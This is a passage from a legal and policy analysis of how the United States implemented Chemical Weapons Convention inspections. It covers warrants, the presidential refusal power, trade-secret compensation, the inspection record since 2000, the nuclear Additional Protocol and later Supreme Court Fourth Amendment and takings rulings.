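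If the foreign government offers only its own suspicions, the judge should deny the application. The tenant has committed no offense by refusing, and the United States must then rely on the treaty's constitutional clause.

The result could be different if the accuser supplied invoices for ten tons of thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that can be converted into mustard gas in one step. American customs records might confirm the delivery, and a former employee might describe sealed drums and gas masks in a building that has never produced ink. Together, this evidence could give a judge probable cause to issue a warrant. The warrant would list the areas, computers and records the team could inspect, the samples it could take, the hours of the search and the name of each inspector.

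Asking for consent first warns the tenant, who may have time to remove evidence while officials look for a judge. The State Department can reduce this risk by waiting to give notice until the team is close to the building and the warrant application is ready. If the FBI already has probable cause, it could also get an ordinary search warrant for its own criminal investigation, without asking the tenant or bringing in the OPCW.

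### Who comes in and what they may see

An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA may not. The American Forest & Paper Association, which represents paper mills, had asked Congress to keep the two regulators out so that the treaty would not be used to enforce unrelated rules. The FBI agent is presumably there to watch the inspectors for signs of spying. The agent's presence on a routine visit is still awkward, since *Camara* allowed administrative warrants partly because housing inspectors were not looking for evidence of crime.

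The president can object to individual inspectors, a right the treaty already gave him. Section 303 requires him to give great weight to a reasonable belief that the inspector has taken part in terrorism, has done something that would be a felony in the United States, or would threaten national security or the country's "economic well-being". No court can review his objection. Objecting to individuals is more precise than a ban on all inspectors from certain countries, which the Senate rejected in April 1997.

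Once inside, the team may look at anything on the premises related to whether the site is complying with the treaty, unless a warrant or facility agreement sets narrower limits. Section 304 excludes several kinds of information:

- finances, prices, sales and marketing, apart from shipments
- personnel, research and patents
- records kept for environmental and workplace safety rules

The Act also excludes searches of people entering or leaving and of their personal cars as they leave. All these exclusions have an exception, "unless required by the Convention", so they do little to protect a company if the treaty entitles inspectors to the information. A facility agreement offers firmer protection because it must list the equipment, computers and data that are off limits.

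The owner decides whether company staff, the inspectors or someone else takes a chemical sample. The Act also bans sending samples abroad for analysis, a ban that Condition 18 had required. Biden opposed it and argued that it might even help spies, who would know which American laboratories to target. To soften the reaction abroad, officials suggested that the United States could give the OPCW a mobile laboratory to use in any country. According to Smithson, this was unlikely to work because the laboratory was not on the list of approved equipment, the Secretariat had not accredited it, and other governments would doubt an American analysis of an American sample.

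Sections 402 and 403 keep some plants out of the routine system. A company need not report a Schedule 3 chemical, or admit routine inspectors to check on it, if the chemical makes up less than 80 percent of the substance containing it. American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments on 30 percent. Domenici warned that if other countries copied the 80 percent figure, weapons makers would have more places to hide. The Act also exempts chemicals in the last and largest group if they form by accident and leave the plant as waste. This exemption spared paper mills the cost of monitoring their waste. Biden pointed out, however, that checking waste is one of the easiest ways to find a suspicious plant without disrupting its work.

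### Payment for stolen secrets

Hersey and Ventura had complained that an owner had no one to sue after an unlawful inspection. Section 103 addresses this by making the United States responsible for what OPCW inspectors do. If an inspector takes a trade secret, the company can seek compensation from the US government in the Court of Federal Claims. If an inspector or an American official commits some other legal wrong, the company can sue in a district court. The government cannot claim sovereign immunity in either case.

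A company that wants compensation for a stolen secret must first notify the State Department and wait a year while officials try diplomacy and other remedies. It must then present evidence that, if uncontradicted, would be enough for a court to find that an inspector took or revealed its information without permission. After that, the government must disprove the claim. The court must consider, among other things, whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. This addresses much of the problem Rotunda described, in which a foreign rival starts using a formula after the inspector has gone home.

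Leahy thought Congress had made these claims too easy to win. Proving that an inspector did not leak a secret is hard, he said, so the government might settle claims that had no merit. He feared a "legal holdup of the U.S. Treasury". Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, wanted companies to pursue the spy or the foreign business before they asked taxpayers for money. The Act lets American companies sue foreign ones that profit from an inspector's wrongdoing, but it does not require them to do so before claiming money from the U.S. government.

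The government can try to recover what it pays. If a court holds the United States liable for an inspector's actions, the inspector faces at least ten years of sanctions, including frozen assets and a ban on loans from American banks. Foreign companies that knowingly helped reveal the secret face the same penalties. A government that helped faces at least five years without American arms or most foreign aid, although the president can waive this for national security reasons. The inspector's spouse and young children also lose the right to enter the United States. These penalties go well beyond the one in Condition 16.

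Section 404 bars officials from releasing companies' confidential business information under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that opens federal records to the public. An employee who deliberately leaks it can go to prison for up to five years. The original bill had exempted everything the agencies received under the treaty, but Leahy got the committee to limit the exemption to confidential business information so that the public could still learn, for example, how many inspections took place. Officials may share the protected information with the OPCW, congressional committees and other agencies enforcing the law. They must release it if they decide that doing so is in the national interest, normally after giving the company 30 days' notice and a chance to object.

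Small companies can get free help from the Defense Department to prepare for an inspection, as can some larger makers of less dangerous chemicals. Other private owners can ask for the same help but have to pay for it.

Section 503 of the Act allows anyone "subject to a search" to challenge the constitutionality of any part of the law, and the Act does not contain the ban on injunctions that Hersey and Ventura criticized. Until the end of 2000, courts had to put these constitutional challenges ahead of nearly all other civil lawsuits, and a full appeals court had to hear any appeal. Smithson expected the United States to declare its chemical plants around April 2000, so most of that period would be over before an owner had a routine inspection to challenge.

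### The president's power to refuse

In addition to the warrant rules, which protect owners, the act has a national security exception that protects the government. Under Section 307, the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" if he concludes that the visit "may pose a threat" to national security. He can do this even if the owner has consented or a judge would issue a warrant.

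The president's power to refuse inspections is broader than the debate over it suggested. Critics talked mainly about challenge inspections, but "any facility" covers declared chemical plants as well as weapons laboratories, and "a request to inspect" could include a routine visit. The president only has to find that the inspection "may" pose a threat, not that harm is likely. The Act does not require him to publish his reasons or explain them to the owner. It requires an annual report to Congress that describes cases where other countries disrupted or delayed inspections, but it does not require the report to cover inspections that the president refused at home.

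Under Section 307, the threat must be to national security, so a company's trade secrets would not be enough unless they also mattered to the country's defense or other security interests. Section 303 lets the president reject an inspector for economic reasons as well. Section 307 also begins with the words "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". A court or a member of Congress could argue that this bars a president from using the power to hide illegal weapons, but it could equally be a statement of good intentions with no legal effect.

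A court would probably never decide whether a refusal under section 307 was lawful. Section 303 expressly bars judges from reviewing the president's objections to inspectors, and section 307 has no such rule, so a challenger could argue that Congress chose to leave refusals open to review. But in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing a naval shipyard, the Supreme Court held that judges cannot review a decision that a statute leaves to the president's discretion. The phrases "may deny" and "the President determines" in section 307 appear to grant that discretion. A claim that the president had violated the Constitution would stand a better chance, though it is hard to see what constitutional right a refused inspection would violate.

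It would also be hard to find anyone who could sue. The owner usually benefits when the inspectors stay away. The country that asked for the inspection would probably complain to the OPCW, not an American court. A company that wanted to clear its name might object, but it would have to show that the refusal itself had injured it.

### Whether section 307 breaks the treaty

The treaty has no matching exception. As Yoo describes it, a challenged country must give inspectors access "without delay", and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a request only if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither managed access nor the constitutional clause lets a president refuse a valid request on his own authority because he thinks the visit might endanger national security.

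Biden told the Senate in both 1997 and 1998 that refusing a properly authorized inspection would violate the treaty "with few exceptions". In *CWC Implementing Legislation Passed by Senate; Future Uncertain*, a report for the Arms Control Association, Leklem (1998) goes further, arguing that the provision itself violates the treaty's "letter and intent". That claim is too strong, because the section allows the president to refuse an inspection but does not require it, so the law alone does not turn any inspector away. A president could also use the power lawfully, for instance to reject a request that the Executive Council had already stopped. But refusing a valid challenge would almost certainly violate the treaty.

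An American court would probably uphold the refusal anyway. When a treaty and a later statute conflict, American judges apply the statute, and Congress passed this one after the United States had joined the treaty. That rule applies only inside the United States, so other members could still hold the country responsible for breaking the treaty.

The Clinton administration defended the power without much enthusiasm. Smithson reports that some officials called it "boilerplate" that would help against frivolous challenges, while others called it harmless because no president would use it. Biden said the administration had assured senators that passing the law mattered more than correcting its faults. Jon Kyl, who managed the bill on the Senate floor in May 1998, said he did not "know of any objection" to its chemical weapons provisions, although Biden and Domenici both objected that day. In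 a letter, the Chemical Manufacturers Association urged senators to pass the bill, which it called a reasonable way to meet the country's obligations and protect industry, but it did not mention the exception. Smithson says the industry had not asked for it.

Neither of the officials' arguments is convincing. The treaty already provides ways to stop frivolous challenges and to punish countries that make them. Domenici replied that if no president would ever use the power, including it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead".

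A better argument for section 307 is that managed access works when a company can cover a machine or lock a filing cabinet, but even a short visit to a few secret military sites might reveal too much. A president might refuse such a visit and break the treaty with or without Congress's permission, and a law that gives him the decision at least makes clear who is responsible. This would justify a narrow exception for a few government sites, but it does not explain why Congress covered every facility in the country, required only a possible threat and left refusals out of the annual report.

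Critics mainly feared that other countries would copy the American restrictions. José Bustani, who headed the OPCW, told the New York Times that restrictions on inspections would "seriously undermine" the treaty. Biden expected China and Iran to cite the American law when they wanted to keep inspectors out. Domenici compared the law to Saddam Hussein's refusal to open his presidential palaces to United Nations weapons inspectors.

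If Iran passed the same law and used it to block an inspection requested by the United States, the United States could correctly accuse it of violating the treaty. Iran could answer that Congress had given the American president the same power. The other members of the treaty would then have to decide whether to punish Iran for using a power that the United States had also claimed.

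## Inspections since 2000 and the nuclear agreement that copied their terms

The 1998 Act allowed officials to bring foreign inspectors into chemical plants, but companies still had no forms to fill in and no detailed rules to follow. The Commerce Department proposed those rules nine months later, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). It published an interim version on December 30, 1999, and a final one in April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). (The Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, is the same office under a later name.)

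According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *5-Year Review of Industry Implementation* (2006), the United States sent the OPCW its first declarations of industrial plants in March 2000, and inspectors visited the first plant in May. By then the treaty had been in force for three years.

### Four hours to consent

When the OPCW picks an American plant for a routine visit, the State Department sends the owner a formal notice and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks whether the company will consent. The company has four hours to agree, under BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. If it does not, BIS "will seek" an administrative warrant, a firmer commitment than the "may seek" in the Act.

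An owner who consents to an inspection agrees to open any area, item or record that the inspectors need for their task, and to let them interview staff. But the inspectors may not see export-controlled military technology without the government's permission.

If the company thinks a request goes too far, the American official who leads the escorts decides whether it is reasonable. That official answers to the secretary of commerce. This addresses part of Yoo's objection that foreigners would exercise federal power over Americans, though OPCW inspectors still examine the plant.

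BIS also reads the Act as allowing two routine inspections a year at most plants, not one as Pete Domenici had feared.

For challenge inspections, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* sets the same four-hour limit. If the owner does not consent, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal search warrant. Under a milder procedure, BIS can send written questions to a company covered by the rules when another country asks about a possible violation. The company has five working days to answer, and officials need no search warrant because nobody enters the building.

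### What inspectors do at a plant

A plant that makes Schedule 3 or other organic chemicals gets at least five days' notice, and the inspection lasts up to 24 hours. A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice, and the inspection lasts up to four days. BIS can send an advance team, free of charge, to help the company prepare.

The company first briefs the inspectors for up to three hours and then usually drives them around the site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* advises companies to plan the route with the bureau beforehand so that it avoids sensitive areas. Inspectors look for armed guards, decontamination equipment, emergency shelters and other signs that a plant handles the most dangerous chemicals. Many American plants have these features for ordinary safety reasons, so the staff have to explain them.

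Inspectors also check the company's records. At a plant that makes a Schedule 2 chemical, the opening stock plus the amount produced should equal the amount shipped plus the closing stock. If the plant began the year with 40 tons, made 100 and shipped 110, it should have 30 left, and the company must explain any difference. At other plants, spot checks of production logs or utility bills are normally enough. The records stay on site unless the company agrees otherwise.

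The American officials escorting OPCW inspectors disagreed with them several times during the first 18 months, mainly about how much of a plant the inspectors could see. They resolved this partly by adding the tour and defining more clearly where a declared plant ends. The inspectors also began to give better reasons for their requests. The BIS review does not mention any owner who turned a team away.

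The government and the OPCW have made little use of facility agreements and chemical sampling, two procedures that Congress regulated in detail. Congress expected most Schedule 2 plants to have facility agreements, but only two American plants have ever had one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025). By February 2006, inspectors had taken samples at only two industrial inspections worldwide, neither in the United States. The 2025 statement refers to one American inspection that included sampling.

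### Fewer plants and lower costs than predicted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had hosted 67 inspections by February 2006. It marked the hundredth in 2008, when inspectors were coming about once a month, according to *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008). BIS's *FY 2022 Annual Report* records ten inspections of American plants in fiscal 2022, when visits resumed after a break for the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2025 statement gives a figure of 21 for its most recent year, which it does not name. The main text of BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 covers export controls and gives no newer figure. If the yearly number has stayed between ten and 21 apart from the pandemic, the total by the end of 2025 was somewhere between 250 and 450.

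The Office of Technology Assessment had expected that more than 10,000 American plants would have to report, but BIS counted just over 640 in 2006. The exemptions in the 1998 Act may explain part of the difference. With about 600 Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants and a limit of 20 visits a year among them, inspectors would visit an average plant about once in 30 years, compared with the once in 500 years implied by the 1993 estimate.

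The costs were also low. An inspection cost a company about $24,000 on average in the early years, less than half of what BIS had expected, and $11,928 in the 2025 statement. The government spent about twice as much as the company on each visit. BIS estimates the whole industry's yearly labor, including paperwork, at 15,815 hours, or about $894,000.

Barbara Boxer's 1997 estimate of $250,000 to $2 million was about right for the number of plants that actually had to report, though it seemed too low for 10,000 plants. An opponent's figure of more than $200 million a year was more than 200 times too high. The BIS estimate values time at a federal employee's wage and leaves out lost production, but these choices could not plausibly account for the gap.

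### No public record of a warrant

None of these official accounts mentions an owner refusing an inspection, officials obtaining a warrant, or a president blocking a visit under section 307. BIS said in 2008 that the first 100 inspections had taken place with "no reported loss" of confidential business information.

This is good evidence that such events have been rare, but not proof that they never happened. The U.S. Code requires the president to report to Congress on inspections every year in classified and unclassified form, and judges normally hear warrant applications without the owner present. So a refusal that ended in a warrant, or a visit that a president quietly stopped, might never have appeared in a public document. A company might also not know that an inspector had passed on its secrets.

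Even a perfect record of consent would be weak evidence of how often owners might refuse in the future. If the true refusal rate were three percent, the first 100 owners would still all consent about one time in twenty. At 20 visits a year, that rate would produce a refusal every year or two.

The owners also had unusually good reasons to agree. Chemical manufacturers had supported the treaty, the visits were short, and federal escorts helped to protect confidential information. Peter Lichtenbaum, an assistant secretary of commerce, said in 2004 the largest chemical trade group had commended the government's approach, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The owners knew that BIS would ask a judge for a warrant if they refused. Their consent may show that the warrant rules work well as a threat, even if nobody has used them.

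If no owner has made the government get a warrant, no judge has had to decide whether the Act's eight-point application satisfies the Fourth Amendment. *Barlow's* suggests that it does for a plant chosen at random. The visits so far have also been routine, so they don't show how an owner facing an accusation would respond.

### The challenge inspections that never came

Hersey and Ventura cited a forecast of 120 challenge inspections a year. The OPCW (2025) recorded no requests for one in its report on 2024, and no member is known to have requested one in any earlier year. Members have repeatedly asked the organization to stay ready for a challenge inspection, according to a separate OPCW (2025) report on its readiness, and its inspectors still train for one.

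Members have instead used less confrontational methods. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions to Syria, and in 2024 it sent experts to Ukraine at Ukraine's request. In November 2026 it offered to help Sudan look into reports of a secret stock of chlorine weapons. Some members had asked for an explanation under the treaty article that also provides for challenge inspections, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The report does not mention a request for a challenge inspection.

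A government may avoid a formal challenge because it might have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, or might face a challenge in return. Nobody has tested the part of the American system that caused the most argument. Officials have never had to ask a judge for a criminal warrant based only on a foreign government's accusation, and the United States has never had to tell the OPCW that its Constitution prevents a search.

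### Whether the American exceptions weakened the treaty

Amy Smithson, Joe Biden and Domenici warned that other countries would copy the American limits on inspections. It is unclear how many have. Britain is stricter with its companies and requires them by law to give OPCW inspectors access to their sites, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. An American owner, by contrast, can refuse the first request without giving a reason.

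A more basic problem in 2006 was that only 35 percent of members had passed all the measures the treaty required, according to figures in the BIS review. A government that had never required its companies to report or admit inspectors could obstruct an inspection without relying on an American precedent.

Routine inspections have continued despite the American exceptions, and the OPCW carried out 200 at industrial sites worldwide in 2024. The American ban on sending samples abroad probably did little damage in the early years, because inspectors rarely took samples from industry. The critics worried most about section 307 and other ways to block a challenge inspection. Their prediction remains untested because no country has faced a challenge inspection.

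The harm from the American delay before 2000 is easier to see, because several governments threatened to stop inspections at their own plants. More recently, the United States has hurt the OPCW by not paying its dues. In November 2026 the organization was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of American arrears. It warned that it might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

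### The Additional Protocol

The United States has also agreed to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into some private buildings. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program while the IAEA was visiting its declared sites. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each country signs separately. The protocol requires governments to provide more information and lets inspectors visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as a factory that makes parts for uranium centrifuges. These visits are known as "complementary access".

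American governments accepted the visits largely to persuade other countries to do the same. The visits are not meant to show that the United States has no nuclear weapons, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes it as a nuclear weapons state.

The United States signed its nuclear protocol in June 1998, four months before the chemical weapons Act became law. The Senate approved it in March 2004, after President George W. Bush urged senators to act. Congress passed the implementing statute in December 2006, and the protocol took effect on January 6, 2009. Senate approval came almost six years after signature, compared with just over four for the chemical treaty. The nuclear protocol had no deadline or trade penalties to put pressure on senators.

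The United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006 follows the 1998 Act closely, though Congress made several changes. An owner may again refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and officials may then ask a judge for an administrative warrant by submitting a sworn statement that covers eight points.

| Subject | Chemical inspections | Nuclear inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's right to refuse | For any reason or none | For any reason or none |
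| Warrant for a routine visit | Administrative, if the site was chosen under the treaty's rules | Administrative, if a neutral plan led to the site |
| Warrant for a visit based on suspicion | Criminal | Administrative, with probable cause to believe that a required report is wrong or incomplete |
| Entry without consent or a warrant | No provision | Possible when the protocol requires access within two hours, if the Fourth Amendment allows it |
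| National security | The president may refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat" | The protocol excludes activities of "direct national security significance" |
| Managed access | Covers sensitive sites and unrelated confidential information | Covers sensitive nuclear information, safety, trade secrets and national security |
| Nationality of inspectors | The president can object to individuals | Citizens of countries on the US list of terrorism sponsors may not inspect |
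| American escorts | An FBI agent must attend; environmental and workplace safety regulators may not | No FBI requirement; the same regulators and mine safety officials may not attend |
| Stolen trade secrets | The company can claim compensation from the US government | No similar provision |

The 2006 Act states the rule from *Barlow's* more clearly than the 1998 Act. Officials must show either that a neutral plan led them to the site or that specific evidence gives them probable cause. To show probable cause, they need evidence that a report is false and that proof of this is at the site, but the Act still calls the warrant administrative. Congress therefore did not repeat Condition 28, which requires a criminal warrant for every refused challenge inspection. This suggests that Condition 28 was a political choice and that the Constitution may allow a less strict requirement. No court has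 confirmed this, and nuclear visits to American companies are less likely than chemical inspections to begin with an accusation.

The provision for entry without a warrant applies only when IAEA inspectors are already at a nuclear site and ask to see another part of it. In *Dewey*, the Supreme Court had mentioned nuclear power as an industry that might qualify for warrantless inspections. Congress allowed such entry only where the Fourth Amendment does, which left the limits to the courts.

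The ban on inspectors from countries that sponsor terrorism resembles Condition 31, which the Senate removed from the chemical treaty's resolution in 1997. Other countries were less likely to bar American inspectors in return under the nuclear protocol, because the United States accepted inspections it could have avoided altogether.

### An exclusion that the other side accepted

The protocol's national security exclusion is narrower than section 307, and using it does not breach the agreement, because the IAEA accepted the exclusion as part of the protocol. It applies only when a visit or a report would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to places or information connected with them. The protocol gives the president no general power to stop a visit on the ground that it might harm American interests.

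The government also applies the exclusion while preparing its yearly list for the IAEA. Federal agencies check every activity and location for national security problems before BIS sends the list, and Congress reviews it too. A secret laboratory can stay off the list, so officials do not have to turn inspectors away at its gate. But the IAEA may not know what the government has left out.

If the exclusion does not apply, the government can still ask for managed access to protect trade secrets or sensitive nuclear information. Under the protocol, managed access must still let inspectors check that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The chemical treaty's rules on managed access set a similar limit.

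The United States could get this exclusion because it was accepting inspections voluntarily. It already had nuclear weapons, and the other countries wanted it to share some of the burden of inspection. The chemical treaty barred reservations to its main articles and required every member to give up the same weapons and accept the same duties, so an exclusion in that treaty would also have been available to Iran.

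Information on visits under the protocol is scarce. The BIS report for fiscal 2022 lists 257 changes and new activities in the yearly declaration and 479 exports of nuclear equipment and materials. It counts the year's chemical inspections but not IAEA visits to American companies. The protocol therefore provides even less evidence than the chemical treaty about how American owners respond to foreign inspectors.

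### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories and admit international visitors. It would also have allowed investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

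According to the BIS report for fiscal 2022, the American government objected to the draft because it thought the text would not make anyone more confident that countries were obeying the ban, would put national security and confidential business information at risk, and would weaken existing barriers to the spread of biological weapons.

Critics of the chemical treaty had made similar complaints, but inspections are harder to design for biology. A plant that makes nerve gas on a large scale needs tons of ingredients, which inspectors can compare with its records. A laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample and destroy it before inspectors arrive. A valuable strain is also easier to steal than a chemical process, because a thief can grow more from a few living cells. The drug industry, which had the most to lose from such a theft, was much less willing to accept routine visits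 than chemical manufacturers had been.

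## Court rulings since 2014 that would shape a new inspection law

No owner is known to have challenged the inspection rules of the 1998 Act in court. But several rulings since 2014 affect what a new inspection law could demand of private owners. They came in cases about a poisoned doorknob, motel guest books, phone records, union organizers on a strawberry farm and an immigration raid.

### A poisoned doorknob and the reach of the treaty power

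The Supreme Court has reviewed only one part of the Act, its criminal ban on chemical weapons. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, spread two toxic chemicals on a close friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob after learning that her husband had fathered the friend's child. She had stolen one of them, an arsenic compound, from her employer and bought the other online. Federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon. Bond argued that the Act did not cover her conduct and that, if it did, it exceeded Congress's power. The government had dropped its argument that the Act regulated interstate commerce, so it had to rely on the treaty. In *Missouri v. Holland* the Court had said that a valid treaty lets Congress pass laws it could not otherwise pass.

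In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse Bond's conviction under the federal chemical weapons law. Her crime caused one minor thumb burn, and Chief Justice John Roberts described it as "an amateur attempt by a jilted wife to injure her husband's lover", according to the ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says*. The Constitution leaves local crime mainly to the states, so Roberts would not read the law to cover Bond unless Congress had clearly said so. The six justices who joined the majority opinion did not decide how far the treaty power goes.

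Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito thought the Act plainly covered Bond's conduct and went beyond Congress's power. According to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, all three thought judges should enforce limits on the subjects a treaty can cover, but only Scalia and Thomas also took a narrow view of Congress's power to carry treaties out. Scalia argued that Congress may help the president make treaties, for example by paying negotiators, but that a treaty, once made, gives Congress no new power to pass laws.

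Even these opinions would probably leave most of an inspection law valid. Alito accepted that controlling real chemical weapons is a proper subject for a treaty. Under Scalia's view, Congress could still regulate chemical plants that sell goods across state lines. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that the commerce power was not before the Court. A new statute should therefore rely on that power as well as the treaty, and clearly define which sites it covers. The commerce power argument would be weakest for a private house named in a challenge inspection.

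### Motel guest books and the right to a review

Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, cars and payments, and to show these records to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused risked arrest on the spot, six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel operators sued, bringing a facial challenge, which contests a rule as written rather than any particular search made under it.

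Hotel operators won *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) in the Supreme Court by five votes to four. Justice Sonia Sotomayor held that owners must have the chance to have a neutral decision-maker review an inspector's demand before they can be penalized for refusing it. She thought this would burden the police little, because an officer could fill in a subpoena form at the front desk, and an owner who objected could ask an administrative law judge to cancel it. The officer could guard the register in the meantime if he reasonably suspected that someone might alter it. The police could also still use an administrative warrant, even if a judge had issued it without hearing the owner. The Court's acceptance of such warrants weakens Rotunda's complaint that chemical companies would get no hearing before a search.

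The city also argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry. Sotomayor replied that the Court had recognized only four in 45 years: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. Unlike those trades, she wrote, running a hotel did not pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Hotels needed licenses and had to meet sanitary standards, but so many businesses face similar rules that treating them as sufficient would let the exception "swallow the rule". Even if hotels were closely regulated, the ordinance would fail the *Burger* test because the police could inspect any hotel as often as they liked.

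In dissent, Scalia thought it reasonable for an officer to look through a guest register, because criminals used cheap motels to hold migrants for ransom and to sell children for sex. In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, published on the day of the ruling, Little reads the decision as narrowing the exception for closely regulated industries.

A chemical plant is more like a mine than a motel, because an accident there can kill people. Congress could still try to make chemical plants the fifth industry that officials can inspect without a warrant, as Stockton and his co-authors proposed in 1992. But Congress would gain little, since officials can easily get a warrant for a randomly chosen plant. A court might also strike down the whole program, because *Patel* lets owners challenge an inspection law as a whole before any inspector has abused it.

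### Records that another company holds

An agency that cannot easily enter a building might try to get the owner's records from someone else. This has been easier since the 1970s because of the "third-party doctrine", which holds that people who give information to a bank or telephone company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government, so the Fourth Amendment does not protect it. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains. Police investigating robberies had obtained records of where Timothy Carpenter's phone had been, using a court order but no warrant. The Court held that obtaining a week or more of these records was a search, because they gave a detailed picture of his life and he could not avoid creating them without giving up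 his phone.

The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. It held by six votes to three that police conducted a search when they obtained Okello Chatrie's location data from Google, although the data covered only two hours. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police got a warrant ordering Google to provide data on every phone within 150 meters around that time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police chose nine for a closer look and then asked for the names of three, including Chatrie. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Alito, in dissent, said the rule for bank records should apply because Chatrie had chosen to switch the tracking on.

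Both cases protect personal information. A factory's production log does not reveal private details such as someone's visits to a doctor, so these rulings do not prevent a law from making companies report what they make and ship. They do make it riskier for officials without a warrant to collect a customer's private files from the company that stores them. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) makes a similar distinction for rented computing power: figures on how much a customer uses get less protection than the customer's encrypted content.

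The Court left the appeals court to decide whether Chatrie's warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled at least its later stages invalid because they gave officers no criteria for choosing whose data to examine. An inspection warrant could have the same flaw if it let inspectors decide, once inside, which rooms or computers to search next.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the police had searched Chatrie's data, but his reason was that the data were Chatrie's property. He also repeated an older rule that a search by a private party counts as a government search if officials enlisted that party to carry it out. That rule supports treating OPCW inspectors as part of the government when American officials bring them into a plant.

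### When a right of entry becomes a taking

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) greatly strengthened Rotunda's argument that the inspectors' lasting right to enter was itself a taking of property. California let union organizers onto farms to speak to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. After a strawberry grower sued, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the state had taken the growers' right to keep people out and had to pay for it, even though the organizers would be there only part of the time.

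Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten ordinary government inspections. Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, said most health and safety inspections would be safe, and he described three kinds of entry that are not takings:

- an isolated trespass
- an entry that the law has traditionally allowed, including a search that complies with the Fourth Amendment
- access that an owner grants in return for a permit, license or registration, if the condition is related to the benefit and proportionate to the risk

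A visit under a valid warrant falls into the second group, but a permanent post is harder to justify. If a new agreement put inspectors at a company's gate for years, as the INF Treaty did in Utah, the government would be wise to get the company's consent or be ready to pay the company.

The third group suggests that Congress could instead make companies accept inspections as a condition of a license. But permission to do business is not always a benefit that the government can trade for access. In a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Court held that selling produce across state lines was not a special government benefit. Section 102 of the 1998 Act also rules out such trades for chemical inspections.

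Inspectors can also take property by revealing what they learn. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which Rotunda cited on trade secrets, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data in order to sell pesticides. Congress later let the agency disclose some of the data and use them when considering competitors' products. Whether the government owed compensation depended on what it had promised. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed secrecy for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. Companies that submitted data after 1978 knew the new rules and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell their products.

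A promise of secrecy therefore strengthens a company's claim. Section 404 of the 1998 Act contains such a promise, and section 103 gives companies a way to collect if an inspector breaks it. Under a new law, the government could not avoid paying just by warning owners that inspectors would share their secrets, because an owner who has to admit inspectors has not agreed to exchange those secrets for a benefit. *Monsanto* does help the government in that the company could seek payment afterwards but could not stop the disclosure program in advance on the ground that it took the company's property.

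### An immigration raid and the limits of administrative warrants

In 2025 the government asked a judge in Galveston, Texas, for an administrative warrant to search a private business, including its locked rooms, for people in the country illegally. In the Southern District of Texas' *In re Sealed Search Warrant Application* (2025), issued on May 27, Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused for three reasons:

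1. The search was in substance criminal, because the owner could face criminal penalties for employing unauthorized workers.
2. Federal criminal procedure already has a warrant for finding and seizing a person, and officials should have used it.
3. The application named specific suspects but asked for power to look anywhere for anyone who might be in the country illegally. The Fourth Amendment forbids such a "general warrant".

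The government had relied on a 1981 appeals court decision that allowed administrative warrants for immigration raids, in a case about the restaurant Blackie's House of Beef. The judges had reasoned that employers faced no penalty for hiring unauthorized workers. Congress introduced criminal penalties in 1986, so Edison thought the decision had lost its basis. He noted that the district court could not review his refusal but the government could apply again. The application is under seal, so the public might not learn of a second attempt.

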